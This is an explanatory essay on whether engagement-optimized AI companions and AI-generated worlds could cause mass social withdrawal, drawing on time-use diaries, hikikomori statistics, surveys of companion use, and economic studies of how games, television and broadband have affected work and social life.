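# Could engagement-optimized AI companions and virtual worlds cause mass social withdrawal?

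## What is social withdrawal, and how common is it now?

Social withdrawal is a lasting drop in the time a person spends on work or study, with other people, or both. Mass withdrawal is social withdrawal common enough to show in national averages for work or for time with others. Long before AI worked well, people asked whether television or video games could cause it, and some economists suspect that video games draw young men out of work. AI companions and AI-generated worlds have revived the question. An AI companion is a chatbot or character that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, even if the company didn't sell it for that purpose. An AI-generated world is an environment that users can explore or play in, with scenes, events or characters that AI generates as they go. Companies can train or adjust either product to increase how long people use it, how many messages they send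 or how often they return, which is called engagement optimization. The worry is that products optimized this way would keep large numbers of people at home and alone. Judging that requires knowing how much time people already spend alone and how many of them use companions.

### Work, company and loneliness

The two parts of the definition, withdrawing from work and spending less time with people, don't always occur together. A programmer who moves from an office to a spare bedroom works the same hours but sees fewer people. Someone who quits a job to play games with two flatmates has withdrawn from work but may have more company than before. So it makes sense to track work separately from in-person time, meaning the time people report in surveys or diaries as spent face to face with others.

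Loneliness is a third thing, a feeling, and it can fall as time alone rises. Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?* reports that Americans spend more time alone as they age, but that surveys do not show that they are necessarily lonely. In the UK, 14% of people aged 18 to 29 say they often feel lonely, compared with 7% of those in their sixties, according to *All by myself* (Pandya, 2026), an analysis for the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank. Pandya acknowledges that some of this gap may exist only because young adults talk about mental health more readily.

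*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. Those who cope by scrolling found it about as helpful as those who cope by seeing someone in person found doing that. These are self-reports, and something can bring momentary relief without helping for long. But if they are roughly right, a product could make people feel less lonely while they see less of each other, and a researcher who measured only loneliness would miss the withdrawal.

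### Three ways a technology can relate to company

Suppose a student starts spending an hour a day talking to an AI companion. If the student would otherwise have spent that hour with friends, the companion has replaced in-person time, which researchers call displacement. If the student rehearses a hard conversation with the companion and then goes out and has it, the companion has added to in-person time. If the student would otherwise have watched videos alone, in-person time has not changed. The effect depends on what the student would otherwise have done, which a survey of users cannot measure.

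There is suggestive evidence for more than one of these. Among US teenagers, those with the strongest offline support also report the strongest sense of belonging online, which *Where Teens Find Belonging* (Chidekel, Ho and colleagues, 2025) takes as a sign that digital spaces extend in-person connection. It could equally be that sociable teenagers do well everywhere. For companions, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites interviews with 14 users of the companion app Replika, who often talked to it in spare moments, before bed or over lunch. The bedtime chats seem to fill time users would have spent alone, but lunch is less clear, since many people could eat it with a colleague. The same app can plausibly do all three things for different users, so the national effect depends on how common each one is.

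### What time diaries record

The best US evidence on in-person time comes from the American Time Use Survey, which has run since 2003. Interviewers telephone one person per sampled household and ask what they did from 4 a.m. the previous day to 4 a.m. on the day of the call, how long each activity lasted, and who was in the room or came along. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. The newest release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), has no diaries for September 30 to November 11, 2025, because a government shutdown stopped interviews. The bureau reweighted the rest of the quarter to compensate and says it cannot quantify the effect.

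The diaries count time with nobody physically present as time alone, even if the person spends it on the phone with a friend. Apart from childcare, the interviewers record only the main activity, so an evening on the sofa with family while typing to an AI companion counts as time with others. The diaries can therefore detect a drop in the hours people spend together, but not a drop in the attention they give each other during those hours.

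In 2025 the average American aged 15 or over spent 6.8 waking hours a day alone and 7.3 with others. The age breakdown below comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics*.

| Age | Hours alone | Hours with others | Company not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 5.16 | 6.10 | 2.61 |
| 20–24 | 5.49 | 8.02 | 0.74 |
| 25–34 | 6.37 | 7.80 | 0.75 |
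| 35–44 | 6.10 | 8.48 | 0.74 |
| 45–54 | 6.88 | 7.69 | 0.77 |
| 55–64 | 7.59 | 6.86 | 0.75 |
| 65–74 | 8.13 | 6.25 | 0.66 |
| 75 and over | 8.31 | 5.78 | 0.83 |

The large gap in the record for the youngest group arises mainly because interviewers do not ask who was present in high school classes.

Young people still spend less time alone than any other age group, but their time alone has grown the most. According to Our World in Data (2025), people aged 15 to 29 spent around four hours a day alone in 2010 and around six in 2023, while the increase was much smaller at older ages. Young people's time alone rose slowly in the late 2010s, jumped during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not come back down. The 2025 figures for roughly the same ages range from 5.2 to 6.4 hours, which suggests little change since 2023, but the age bands do not match well enough to be sure. Most of the rise happened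 before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI companions cannot have caused most of it.

Time with friends fell over the same decades. *National Trends for Social Connection*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, shows a drop of 20 hours a month between 2003 and 2020, with smaller drops in time with relatives outside the household and with other people. That comparison ends in the first year of the pandemic, which exaggerates the trend. The decline is smaller in the diary category for socializing as a main activity. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports that time in this category fell from 45 minutes a day to 35 over 20 years, and from an hour to 35 minutes among people aged 15 to 24. The category is narrow, since dinner with friends is recorded as eating.

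Between 2015 and 2025, the share of Americans who socialized on a given day fell from 38% to 30%, and the average time spent socializing, counting those who didn't socialize, fell from 41 minutes a day to 35, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Dividing the average by the share gives about 108 minutes per socializing person in 2015 and about 117 in 2025. Americans are therefore socializing on fewer days, but for at least as long when they do. Over the same decade, time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 minutes a day to 37. These figures are consistent with screens displacing visits, but also with people turning to screens after they had stopped visiting for other reasons.

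Remote work may be another reason people spend time alone. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US full-time workers in the top quarter of earners spend 7.7 waking hours a day alone, compared with 6.1 for the bottom quarter. We wouldn't expect high earners to spend more time alone if time alone mainly reflected people dropping out of society. The gap is consistent with differences in remote work, since 51% of employed college graduates did some work at home on the days they worked, compared with 19% of workers with only a high school education.

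Using British diaries, Pandya found that time alone rose between 2014–15 and 2023 by two hours a day among men aged 18 to 29, to about six and a half hours, and by an hour and a half among women of that age. Time alone fell by one to one and a half hours among women over 60 and men over 70. Paid work done alone accounted for about an hour and a half of the young men's increase. The rise in young people living by themselves explains only a tenth of the increase for the age group. Leisure time spent with others grew by a quarter of an hour.

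So in Britain, young people spent much more time alone while their leisure became slightly more sociable, a different pattern from the American one. Screens may still have played a part that the diaries miss. Other data show 18-to-24-year-olds spending more than six hours a day online, roughly three hours more than the screen time people aged 18 to 29 record in their diaries. Still, a national rise in time alone can include time spent in video meetings, which should be subtracted before the rise is treated as evidence about entertainment.

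### Hikikomori

The most severe form of social withdrawal with an established name is hikikomori, a Japanese word for both the condition and the people who have it. The psychiatrist Tamaki Saitō made the term widely known with a 1998 book. 2010 guidelines from Japan's health ministry define it as avoiding social participation, such as school, work and socializing outside the home, and staying at home, generally for six months or more. A person who goes out but doesn't interact with others still qualifies.

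Japan's Cabinet Office estimated from a November 2022 survey that 1.46 million people aged 15 to 64, about 2% of that age group, were living this way. Most of the people counted do leave the house, for a hobby or a trip to the convenience store, and only a small minority hardly leave their rooms.

No single cause accounts for hikikomori. About one in five of the hikikomori identified in the Cabinet Office's survey blamed the pandemic, and among people over 40 the most common trigger was leaving a job. Trouble with other people at school or work is another frequently reported cause. Mental illness is often involved too. In a Japanese community survey that Koyama and colleagues published in 2010, just over half of those who had ever been hikikomori had also had a psychiatric disorder at some point. None of these causes requires AI, and the Cabinet Office ran its survey in November 2022, when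 OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of the month.

A country could have a serious social withdrawal problem with only a small drop in the average time its people spend with others. If 2% of Americans, roughly the Japanese figure, stopped spending any time with other people, the national average would fall by about nine minutes a day.

### Who uses AI companions, and for how long

De Freitas describes AI companions as conversational systems built for ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationships, and lists some large ones, including XiaoIce with over 660 million users, Character.AI with 28 million active users, and Replika with 2.5 million. Such totals are hard to interpret. For example, *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) gives Replika more than 30 million registered users, twelve times De Freitas's figure.

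Counting apps also misses people who never went looking for a companion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues analyzed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI partners. They found that these relationships often grew out of ordinary practical use of a chatbot, which is the reason for defining a companion by how people use it. Popular posts in one forum are a skewed sample, so the study shows that relationships can start this way, but not how often they do.

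Survey estimates of companion use range from 4% to 72%, mostly because surveys asked different groups and counted different uses. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (*Americans and AI*, 2026). Only 4% said they ever use chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the shares were 7% and 20% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 27% of US adults who use the internet, but it covers many kinds of social and emotional interaction, including advice on life decisions and role-play. A third of that group, or 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend, so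 both surveys put companion use below 10% when defined narrowly.

Young people report more use of AI companions. In the Gallup survey, Gault reported, 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who had were lonelier on average. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads to companion use or the reverse, or whether companions supplement or replace relationships with people. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion also had friends.

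The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which found that 72% of 1,060 US teenagers surveyed had tried an AI companion. This widely cited figure includes teenagers who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as digital friends or characters to talk to, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained. Regular use was lower, with 52% talking to a companion at least a few times a month and 13% doing so daily. Later in 2025, nearly a third of US teenagers told Pew they used chatbots every day for any purpose, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, so companionship probably accounted for a minority of daily use.

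There is little evidence on how much time people spend with AI companions. The closest to a national figure comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Those who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it, counting all kinds of chatbots, while a typical teenager spent about eight hours on all screen entertainment. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". When asked which one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube.

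We can use these numbers to set a rough ceiling on how much socializing companions could have displaced. If the 13% of teenagers who used companions daily in 2025 and the 21% who used them a few times a week all spent a full hour on them each day they used them, the average across all teenagers would be about 13 minutes a day. If all of that time would otherwise have been spent with friends, it would equal roughly half of the 25-minute fall in socializing among Americans aged 15 to 24 over two decades. The true figure is very likely much lower, because the hour includes other uses of AI and some of the time would have been spent alone anyway. But 13 minutes is not trivial, and it would grow if teenagers came to enjoy companions more than they do now.

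## Has better home entertainment led people to work less?

Better home entertainment has probably led some people to work a little less. The best-known estimate is that improvements in video games and other leisure computing cut the working hours of American men in their twenties by about 2% over a decade, though critics doubt that games caused the fall. The arrival of television led some people to retire slightly earlier, but a later expansion of British television seems to have helped mothers into work. People probably don't yet spend enough time with AI companions to have a visible effect on employment, so the case that companions could draw people out of work rests on evidence from older technologies that made free time more enjoyable.

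The estimate for young men comes from *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021), which examines why men aged 21 to 30 had cut back on work more than older men. In the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of employment, younger men's annual working hours fell by 10.9% between the 2000 and 2018 rounds, compared with 7.5% for men aged 31 to 55. (Both figures exclude full-time students under 25.) Time diaries showed that younger men's recreational computing, which covers games, social media, browsing and chatting, rose from 3.3 hours a week in 2004–7 to 6.1 in 2014–17. Games accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Older men stayed at 2.1 hours. The diary category for games includes board games, so Aguiar and colleagues acknowledge that the increase in gaming may have come from board games rather than video games.

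Those trends alone don't show that games reduced work. Men who lost their jobs in the Great Recession had more free time, and some would have spent it on games even if games had never improved. Aguiar and colleagues built a model to separate the two explanations.

### How a better game can act like a pay cut

The model starts with a person who divides the week between paid work and several leisure activities. Total enjoyment from leisure is a sum over the activities:

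$$v=\sum_i \frac{(\theta_i h_i)^{1-1/\eta_i}}{1-1/\eta_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the time spent on activity $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the activity's quality, which rises when, for example, consoles get better graphics. The number $\eta_i$ describes how slowly the activity becomes dull. If it is high, the tenth hour is nearly as enjoyable as the first. The full version also has a term for individual taste.

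People get the most out of their free time when the last hour of each activity is worth the same to them, because otherwise they could gain by moving an hour from one activity to another. If we call that common value $\omega$, the time spent on each activity is:

$$h_i=\theta_i^{\,\eta_i-1}\,\omega^{-\eta_i}$$

When someone gains free time, $\omega$ falls because the best uses of time are already taken. They then spend more time on every activity, with the largest increases where $\eta_i$ is high.

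Economists use Engel curves to show how spending on a good changes with income. A leisure Engel curve does the same for time, showing how the hours spent on one activity change with total leisure. Its elasticity is

$$\beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\bar\eta}$$

where $\bar\eta$ is the average of all the $\eta$'s, weighted by each activity's share of leisure. A $\beta$ of 2 means that 1% more leisure brings 2% more time on the activity. Any activity with a $\beta$ above 1 is a leisure luxury, since its share of free time grows as total free time grows.

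To estimate these elasticities, Aguiar and colleagues needed differences in leisure that were unrelated to how much people liked games. They sorted the diaries of 6,780 young men into 281 groups by education, industry, region and period, so that much of the difference in leisure between groups would come from local job markets, especially during the recession. Averaging within each group also helps because a one-day diary records no time for most activities.

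Recreational computing had the highest elasticity, 2.48, and socializing had the lowest, 0.46. Adding controls for industry brought the estimates closer together, to 1.53 and 0.70. Those controls matter mostly because they put men out of work for at least a year in a separate group, and these men have a lot of free time and spend much of it on computers.

Suppose a young man has 63.4 hours of leisure a week, the average for 2014–17. (This counts sleep, meals and personal care beyond the first seven hours a day.) His employer then cuts his shifts, and his leisure rises by 10%, or 6.3 hours. The table applies both sets of elasticities.

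| Activity | Hours a week, 2014–17 | Baseline β | Hours after the rise | β with industry controls | Hours after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational computing | 6.1 | 2.48 | 7.6 | 1.53 | 7.0 |
| Television and films | 15.8 | 1.19 | 17.7 | 1.18 | 17.7 |
| Socializing | 7.6 | 0.46 | 7.95 | 0.70 | 8.1 |
| Sleep, meals and personal care | 26.0 | 0.76 | 28.0 | 0.84 | 28.2 |
| Other leisure | 8.0 | 0.97 | 8.8 | 1.09 | 8.9 |

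The columns add up to slightly more than 69.7 hours because the researchers estimated each elasticity separately. In the baseline estimates, computing takes an hour and a half of the new free time and socializing about 21 minutes. With industry controls, computing takes about 56 minutes and socializing about 32. The controlled estimate of computing's elasticity is also imprecise enough that the true value could be 1, in which case computing would not be a luxury.

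Socializing grows in both versions, so computing can be a leisure luxury without crowding out friends. But if the lost shifts involved working alongside colleagues, half an hour of extra socializing would not make up for six hours of lost company. The diaries also show that in 2014–17, men without jobs socialized slightly less than men with jobs (6.8 hours a week against 7.7), even though they had far more free time. The men without jobs spent 12 hours a week on recreational computing, up from 5.4 a decade earlier. Lack of money or poor health could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

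### Separating better games from more free time

People with more free time move along the Engel curve, while better technology shifts the whole curve upward, so that someone with the same amount of free time spends more of it on computing. To measure the shift, Aguiar and colleagues used sleep, meals and personal care as a reference activity because its quality had stayed roughly constant.

Young men's time on that reference activity rose by 6.7% between 2004–7 and 2014–17. The elasticity for computing is about 3.3 times as high, so extra leisure alone should have raised computing by about 22%. It actually rose by 60%. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the remaining 38 points to better technology. (These are differences in logarithms, the usual practice in this kind of work. In ordinary percentages, going from 3.3 to 6.1 hours is a rise of about 85%.)

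A simpler observation also supports the conclusion that computing became more attractive to young men compared with other leisure activities. Their total leisure rose by 2.3 hours a week while their computing rose by 2.7 hours, so they spent less time on all other leisure combined. Extra free time alone would explain this only if people did less other leisure when they had more time, but the estimates suggest that they do more. I think this part of the argument is convincing, and it depends very little on the model.

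The next step is to work out what this did to the value of free time. Computing made up 7.8% of young men's leisure, so a 38% improvement in it has a much smaller effect on leisure as a whole. In the baseline version of the model, the value of an extra free hour rises by

$$\frac{0.078\times 0.383}{1.19}\approx 2.5\%$$

The figure of 1.19 measures how strongly leisure responds to the value of time. Aguiar and colleagues estimated it by comparing how much leisure people have at different ages with how much effort they put into finding lower prices. That effort indicates how much they value an hour at each age.

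People decide whether to work an extra hour by comparing the wage with what the hour is worth to them at home. Making the hour at home 2.5% more valuable therefore affects the decision in the same way as a 2.5% pay cut, so the researchers can use the many existing studies of how people respond to wages. They assume that a 1% pay cut reduces total hours by 0.86%, of which 0.54 percentage points come from workers doing fewer hours and 0.32 from people not working at all. Multiplying 2.5% by 0.86 gives a fall in hours of about 2.2%, or roughly 50 minutes a week.

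In the diaries, young men's working hours fell by 4.5% over the period, and older men's by 1.5%. By these estimates, better computing explains nearly half of the young men's fall and nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two groups, assuming employers would have hired everyone who wanted to work at the going wage. The estimated effect on older men is about zero. Computing improved almost as much for young women as for young men, but it made up only 3.6% of young women's leisure, so the predicted fall in their working hours is 0.8%.

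In the model, a better leisure activity raises the value of an extra free hour only if people don't tire of it quickly. With the baseline numbers, this requires a $\beta$ above about 0.84. Under both sets of estimates, computing is above that threshold and socializing is below it. If evenings with friends became more enjoyable, people would get what they wanted from them sooner and would work slightly more. So the effect of an AI companion on work would depend on whether people use it like a game or like time with friends. The diaries in this study end in 2017, which is too early to tell.

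The model also leaves out habit, because one-day diaries can't show whether playing today changes how much someone wants to play tomorrow. Aguiar and colleagues point out that a recession could push young men into gaming, and they might develop skills and tastes that keep them from going back to work when jobs return. This could be a serious omission for products optimized to bring people back.

### How firm is the 2%?

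The estimate is imprecise. Statistical error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 0.4% to 4%. Changing the two most influential assumed elasticities moves the central estimate between 1.5% and 5.2%. A check against the falling prices of computers and games, which Aguiar and colleagues call a rough guide, suggests a figure in the upper part of that range. Using all other leisure as the reference activity, instead of sleep and meals, gives 3.4%.

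Using the less extreme elasticities with industry controls raises the gain in the value of time from 2.5% to 3.1%. The gain rises because these elasticities make computing less of a luxury, so extra free time explains less of the growth in computing and technology explains more. The headline result therefore doesn't depend on computing being as strong a luxury as the elasticity of 2.48 suggests.

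Aguiar and colleagues note in their *Online Appendix for “Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men”* (2021) that the diaries probably undercount some recreational computing, such as social media, because they focus on main activities. The diaries are also too noisy to confirm the effect directly, even for young men, the group most affected. The change in their working hours has a standard error of one hour a week, more than the 50-minute fall that the model attributes to computing.

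One check does support the model. During the Great Recession, young men's working hours fell by about 10% and their computer use rose by an hour a week. A method that attributed every fall in work to games would have done so here, but the model attributes only about a tenth of the fall to better technology and the rest to other causes, such as employers cutting jobs.

### Games or changing norms?

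The main published objections are to earlier versions of the study. In their 2017 draft, Aguiar and colleagues estimated the fall in hours at 1.5% to 3.0%. The later figure of 2.2% is within that range, so most of the criticism still applies.

In a review of why the share of Americans in work has declined, Abraham and Kearney (2020) object that Aguiar and colleagues had no outside event that gave some young men better games and not others. Without one, their estimate of the effect's size depends on "a good many unverifiable modeling assumptions". Aguiar and colleagues had looked for such an event in the spread of broadband, but fast internet had already reached every US metropolitan area by the time the diaries began.

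Abraham and Kearney also ask why better games would lead young men but not older men to work less, when both can buy the same games. They suggest that young men may feel less stigma about being out of work and playing games at a parent's house. On that account, attitudes changed first and games filled the time. The published paper confirms that older men didn't take up gaming. This explains why the model shows no effect on their work, but not why they were uninterested. Perhaps people who grew up with consoles have skills that make games more fun. If so, the effect should last into their thirties and forties, which later diaries could show.

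*Xboxes and Ex-workers?* (Kimbrough, 2019) uses the same diaries to develop the argument about norms. Young men's gaming rose from 2.3 hours a week in 2003–5 to 4.0 in 2015–17, but their television viewing fell by more. The increase in gaming was concentrated among men living with their parents, whose average rose from about two hours a week in 2004–6 to over six in 2015–17. Other young men also started at about two hours but were still averaging under three by 2015–17. Men born after 1985 also kept playing a little later into their twenties. At 23 they played about as much as men born in 1982–85 had played at 21, though the difference between the two groups had shrunk by age 25. Kimbrough argues that better technology should have affected all young men in similar ways, whereas a change in norms would mainly affect students and men without jobs.

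The fall in television viewing is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because the model predicts that as games improve, people will switch to them from other leisure and the value of free time will still rise. Aguiar and colleagues also used days with major sports broadcasts to test whether television and computing compete for the same hours. People watched about 11 more minutes of television on those days and spent no less time on computers. That rules out close day-to-day competition, though people could still drop television for games over several years.

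Employed men may also have spent more time gaming. Aguiar and colleagues, who define the groups slightly differently, find that employed young men's gaming rose from 1.9 to 3.2 hours a week.

Kimbrough's best evidence concerns men who had recently left work. The diary survey recontacts people a few months after an employment interview, so it can identify men who had a job at the first contact but not the second. If these men had left work to play games, they should have been playing a lot. In 2010–17 they averaged between 4.1 and 5.5 hours a week, depending on whether they were looking for work, studying or neither. Employed men averaged 3.0 hours, and the differences between them and the men who had recently left work were not statistically significant. Men who had been out of the labor force for longer averaged 10.4 hours.

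This makes it unlikely that many young men quit their jobs in order to play. It is weaker evidence against the published estimate, which implies only a small effect on employment. I calculate from the model's numbers that better computing accounts for about 0.7 points of the 2.8-point fall in the percentage of young men with jobs. On that estimate, most men who left work would have left for other reasons, so we wouldn't expect the average man who left to be a heavy gamer. The 10.4 hours could also mean that games make it easier for men who are already out of work to stay out. Or the men most attached to games may always have been the least likely to work. One-day diaries can't separate these explanations.

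The disagreement about norms is partly about what counts as technology, because the model treats any change in young men's average taste for computing as an improvement in its quality. If gaming became more acceptable for a 25-year-old, free time would become more valuable and work would fall, but for a social reason. If it became more acceptable to be unemployed, games might have had little to do with the fall in work. Kimbrough's results fit either possibility. I think gaming probably reduced young men's working hours somewhat, but the evidence for any particular number is weak.

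### Did young men come back to work?

Charles Hughes of the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, raised a different problem with the 2017 draft. Men aged 21 to 30 worked an average of 33 hours a week in January 2004, 29 in January 2010 and 33 again in May 2017, according to figures from the economist Ernie Tedeschi. Their hours rose during the recovery even though games presumably didn't get worse. Hughes also compared countries where people spend heavily on games. In Japan and the UK, the gap in employment rates between men in their late twenties and men aged 35 to 44 was about the same as in 2000. The gap had grown in South Korea, but it began growing in the early 1990s.

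The recovery shows that the job market matters much more than games. Games could still have an effect, since a loss of 50 minutes a week over a decade would be easy to miss beside a four-hour swing. The survey data that Aguiar and colleagues use, which exclude younger full-time students, also show a weaker recovery than Tedeschi's figures. In those data, hours rose after 2011 but were still well below their 2007 level at the end of the series. The international comparison is similarly limited, because the model predicts an effect on employment too small to stand out in national rates. Still, if games were a major cause of young men leaving work, I would expect some sign of it in Japan or the UK.

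A fairer test of whether better home entertainment led young men to work less is the gap between younger and older men, since the state of the economy affects both. After the recession, the gap in the share who had not worked at all during the year narrowed only modestly, which fits the theory. But the data end with work done in 2017, and Americans of all ages have kept spending more time on games and leisure computer use since then, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It would count against the theory if the gap closed while young men's gaming kept rising. A gap that persisted when jobs were plentiful would support the theory, though norms could also explain it.

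### When television arrived

Television offers better evidence on cause and effect, because it reached different places at different times for reasons that had little to do with people's jobs. Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, used Social Security work histories to study television's regulated rollout in the United States. They estimate that the launch of a station reduced the probability of working by around 0.3 percentage points, mainly because older people retired earlier.

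*Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, breaks down the results by age. Employment among people over 50 fell by about 0.3 points after a launch, and the effect grew over the following years. For people under 50, the estimate was about a third as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On average, people retired about two months earlier.

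The effect was therefore real but small, and concentrated among people who were already close to stopping work. That makes sense if entertainment mostly influences people who could easily decide either way. A 63-year-old who can afford to retire may need only a slightly better reason to do so, while a 35-year-old with a family and a mortgage would need a much stronger one. Young men whose parents can support them may be more like the 63-year-old than the 35-year-old.

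The 0.3 points is the effect of one extra station, and a city could gain several, so television's total effect could have been larger. Even the effect of one station is not far below the 0.7 points I calculated for games and young men. Still, Fenton and Koenig conclude that entertainment affected overall trends in work less than earlier models had suggested. Aguiar and colleagues' estimate also comes from a model, which is some reason to suspect that it is too high, although it concerns a different technology and a younger group.

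Better television can also lead people to work more. Between 2008 and 2012, the UK replaced analogue television with digital, region by region, on a schedule based on the technical features of transmitters built decades earlier. *Television and the Labor Supply* (Nieto Castro, 2025) compared more than 40,000 small areas that switched at different times and found that employment rose after the switch. The increase came from mothers, mainly through part-time work. Children watched more television, and mothers did less housework.

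*Television and the Labour Supply* (Nieto, 2020), an earlier draft, estimates the size of the effect, though the published figures may differ. For people with only ordinary free television, the number of channels rose from 5 to 40, and national viewing time was about 10% higher during the switchover than before it. Employment rose by 0.6 percentage points overall and by 2.4 points among mothers, with no clear effect on fathers or on people without children. The gains were largest for single parents and for parents with several children. Employment also rose among people on low incomes, who would struggle most to pay for childcare, and fell among the better off. People who didn't own a television showed no significant change, as we would expect if television was the cause.

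A gain of 2.4 points seems large for a change that added at most 22 minutes a day to children's viewing. Some of it may be due to chance or to other changes in these families' lives. But children's viewing could plausibly free parents to work. The games model leaves out this effect, because everyone in it enjoys their own leisure and nobody has children to look after. An AI companion that kept a child occupied could free a parent to work in the same way, however it affected the child's time with other people.

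### Cheaper leisure over the long run

The studies above each follow one technology over a few years or decades. In *Cheap Thrills*, Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) study how recreation has become much cheaper over the last century while people have worked fewer hours. They built a model of the whole economy in which wages, recreation prices and hours can all change together, and fitted it to data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They conclude that cheaper recreation can explain a large fraction of the decline in hours.

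The effect of cheaper entertainment is hard to isolate because many other things changed over the same century. Wages rose, for example, and richer people may choose to work less even if entertainment costs the same. A 2021 draft, also titled *Cheap Thrills*, partly addresses this by using differences in what people buy for recreation. If cheaper entertainment leads people to work less, a group that spends mostly on things that became much cheaper should have cut its hours more than a group that spends mostly on things that didn't. This is better than comparing two long-run trends, but the groups may also differ in other ways that affect how much they work.

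Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Fenton and Koenig's, though both could be right. Fenton and Koenig measured the effect of one improvement, a new television station, in the years soon after launch. A century of cheaper recreation includes radio, films, television, games and much else, and people may have taken decades to adjust by expecting shorter working weeks or planning for longer retirements. I would still give the television study more weight in judging a single new product, because it compares places that got the product with places that hadn't yet. On that evidence, an AI companion about as attractive as early television would probably lead some people who were already close to leaving work to stop working, and have little effect on most others.

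## Have television and the internet reduced time with other people?

Television and fast internet seem to have drawn some people away from clubs, volunteering and local meetings. There is less evidence that they reduced time with friends, although people who gave up Facebook for an experiment saw more of their friends and family. Most of the effects are small. The best-known early finding was that the internet made new users lonelier, but that effect faded within about three years.

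Comparing heavy and light users can't show whether television and the internet reduce time with other people. Loneliness may lead people to watch more television, and sociable people may go online to arrange their social lives. The more convincing studies compare similar people who had better or worse television or internet by chance, for example because a mountain blocked the television signal or an unlucky choice of cable limited internet access.

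### Television in Javanese villages

Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, studied about 600 villages in rural Java, Indonesia. Television stations there broadcast mainly from big cities, and mountains block their signals, so a village with a clear line to the city might receive one or two more channels than a village behind a ridge. Olken compared villages in the same district and used records from 1990, before private television arrived, to check whether they had already differed. After he excluded two areas with extreme reception, the villages with more channels had been much like the rest in their clubs, schools and religious buildings.

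Each extra channel was associated with 14 more minutes a day of watching television and listening to the radio, split evenly between the two (radio reception depends on much the same terrain as television reception). It was also associated with about 7% fewer social groups in the village and 11% lower attendance at group meetings. A typical village had 179 groups, including savings clubs, neighborhood associations and Koran study circles, so 7% is about 12 groups.

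The attendance figure comes from hamlet heads, whom surveyors asked to list every group. Villagers' own reports showed a fall of only 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But villagers reported going to about twice as many meetings as the hamlet heads' lists implied, so the absolute fall was similar on both measures, at roughly one meeting every three months for the average adult.

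Over those three months, the same adult spent about 21 extra hours with television or radio. One missed meeting accounts for only a small part of that, so most of the extra time must have replaced other activities or been spent listening to the radio while doing other things.

Each extra channel lowered attendance at non-religious groups by about 17%, but attendance at religious groups did not fall. The largest losses were in groups tied to village government, such as school committees and volunteer work on public facilities. Savings clubs also declined. In a typical village, 25% of people said that others in general could be trusted, and each extra channel lowered that share by about 4 percentage points. Olken takes the drop in trust as a sign that broadcasts changed people's attitudes as well as how they spent their time.

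A second test used the spread of private television across all of rural Indonesia after 1993. Each additional channel reduced the chance that a person had taken part in any social organization in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points. The test looks at changes over time, so long-standing differences in sociability between places would not explain the drop.

The villages were all building roads, and each extra channel cut attendance at the planning and oversight meetings by about 3%. But as many people spoke at the meetings as before, and Olken found no sign that more of the road money went missing.

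### Broadband in Britain and East Germany

In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022) used a UK survey that followed the same people year after year. They tested whether the social lives of people living near a telephone exchange changed more after 2005, when broadband took off, than those of people living farther away. Broadband ran over the copper telephone wires and lost about half its speed in the first two kilometers from the exchange. British Telecom's predecessors had laid out the network in the 1930s, when the length of the wire made no difference to a phone call. Before 2005, distance from the exchange had no clear relationship with changes in people's social lives.

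The table shows their estimates for a home 1.8 kilometers closer to the exchange, a typical difference between households. The percentage-point changes are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Activity | Share of people | Change with a closer exchange (points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any organization | 28% | −1.3 | Yes |
| Political party | 3% | −0.6 | Yes |
| Voluntary service group | 5% | −0.5 | Yes |
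| Trade union | 15% | −0.5 | Weakly |
| Professional association | 8% | −0.3 | No |
| Environmental group | 3% | −0.1 | No |
| Scouts or guides | 2% | −0.2 | No |
| Cinema at least monthly* | 14% | −0.5 | No |
| Concerts or theater at least monthly* | 5% | −0.1 | No |
| Talking to neighbors most weeks* | 39% | −0.1 | No |
| Meeting friends most weeks* | 46% | 0.0 | No |

*Data to 2008 only.

Organizations as a whole lost about 5% of the people who would otherwise have taken part. Geraci and colleagues estimate this loss at roughly 450,000 residents, less than 1% of the UK population. The proportional losses were much larger for political parties (19%) and voluntary service groups (10%).

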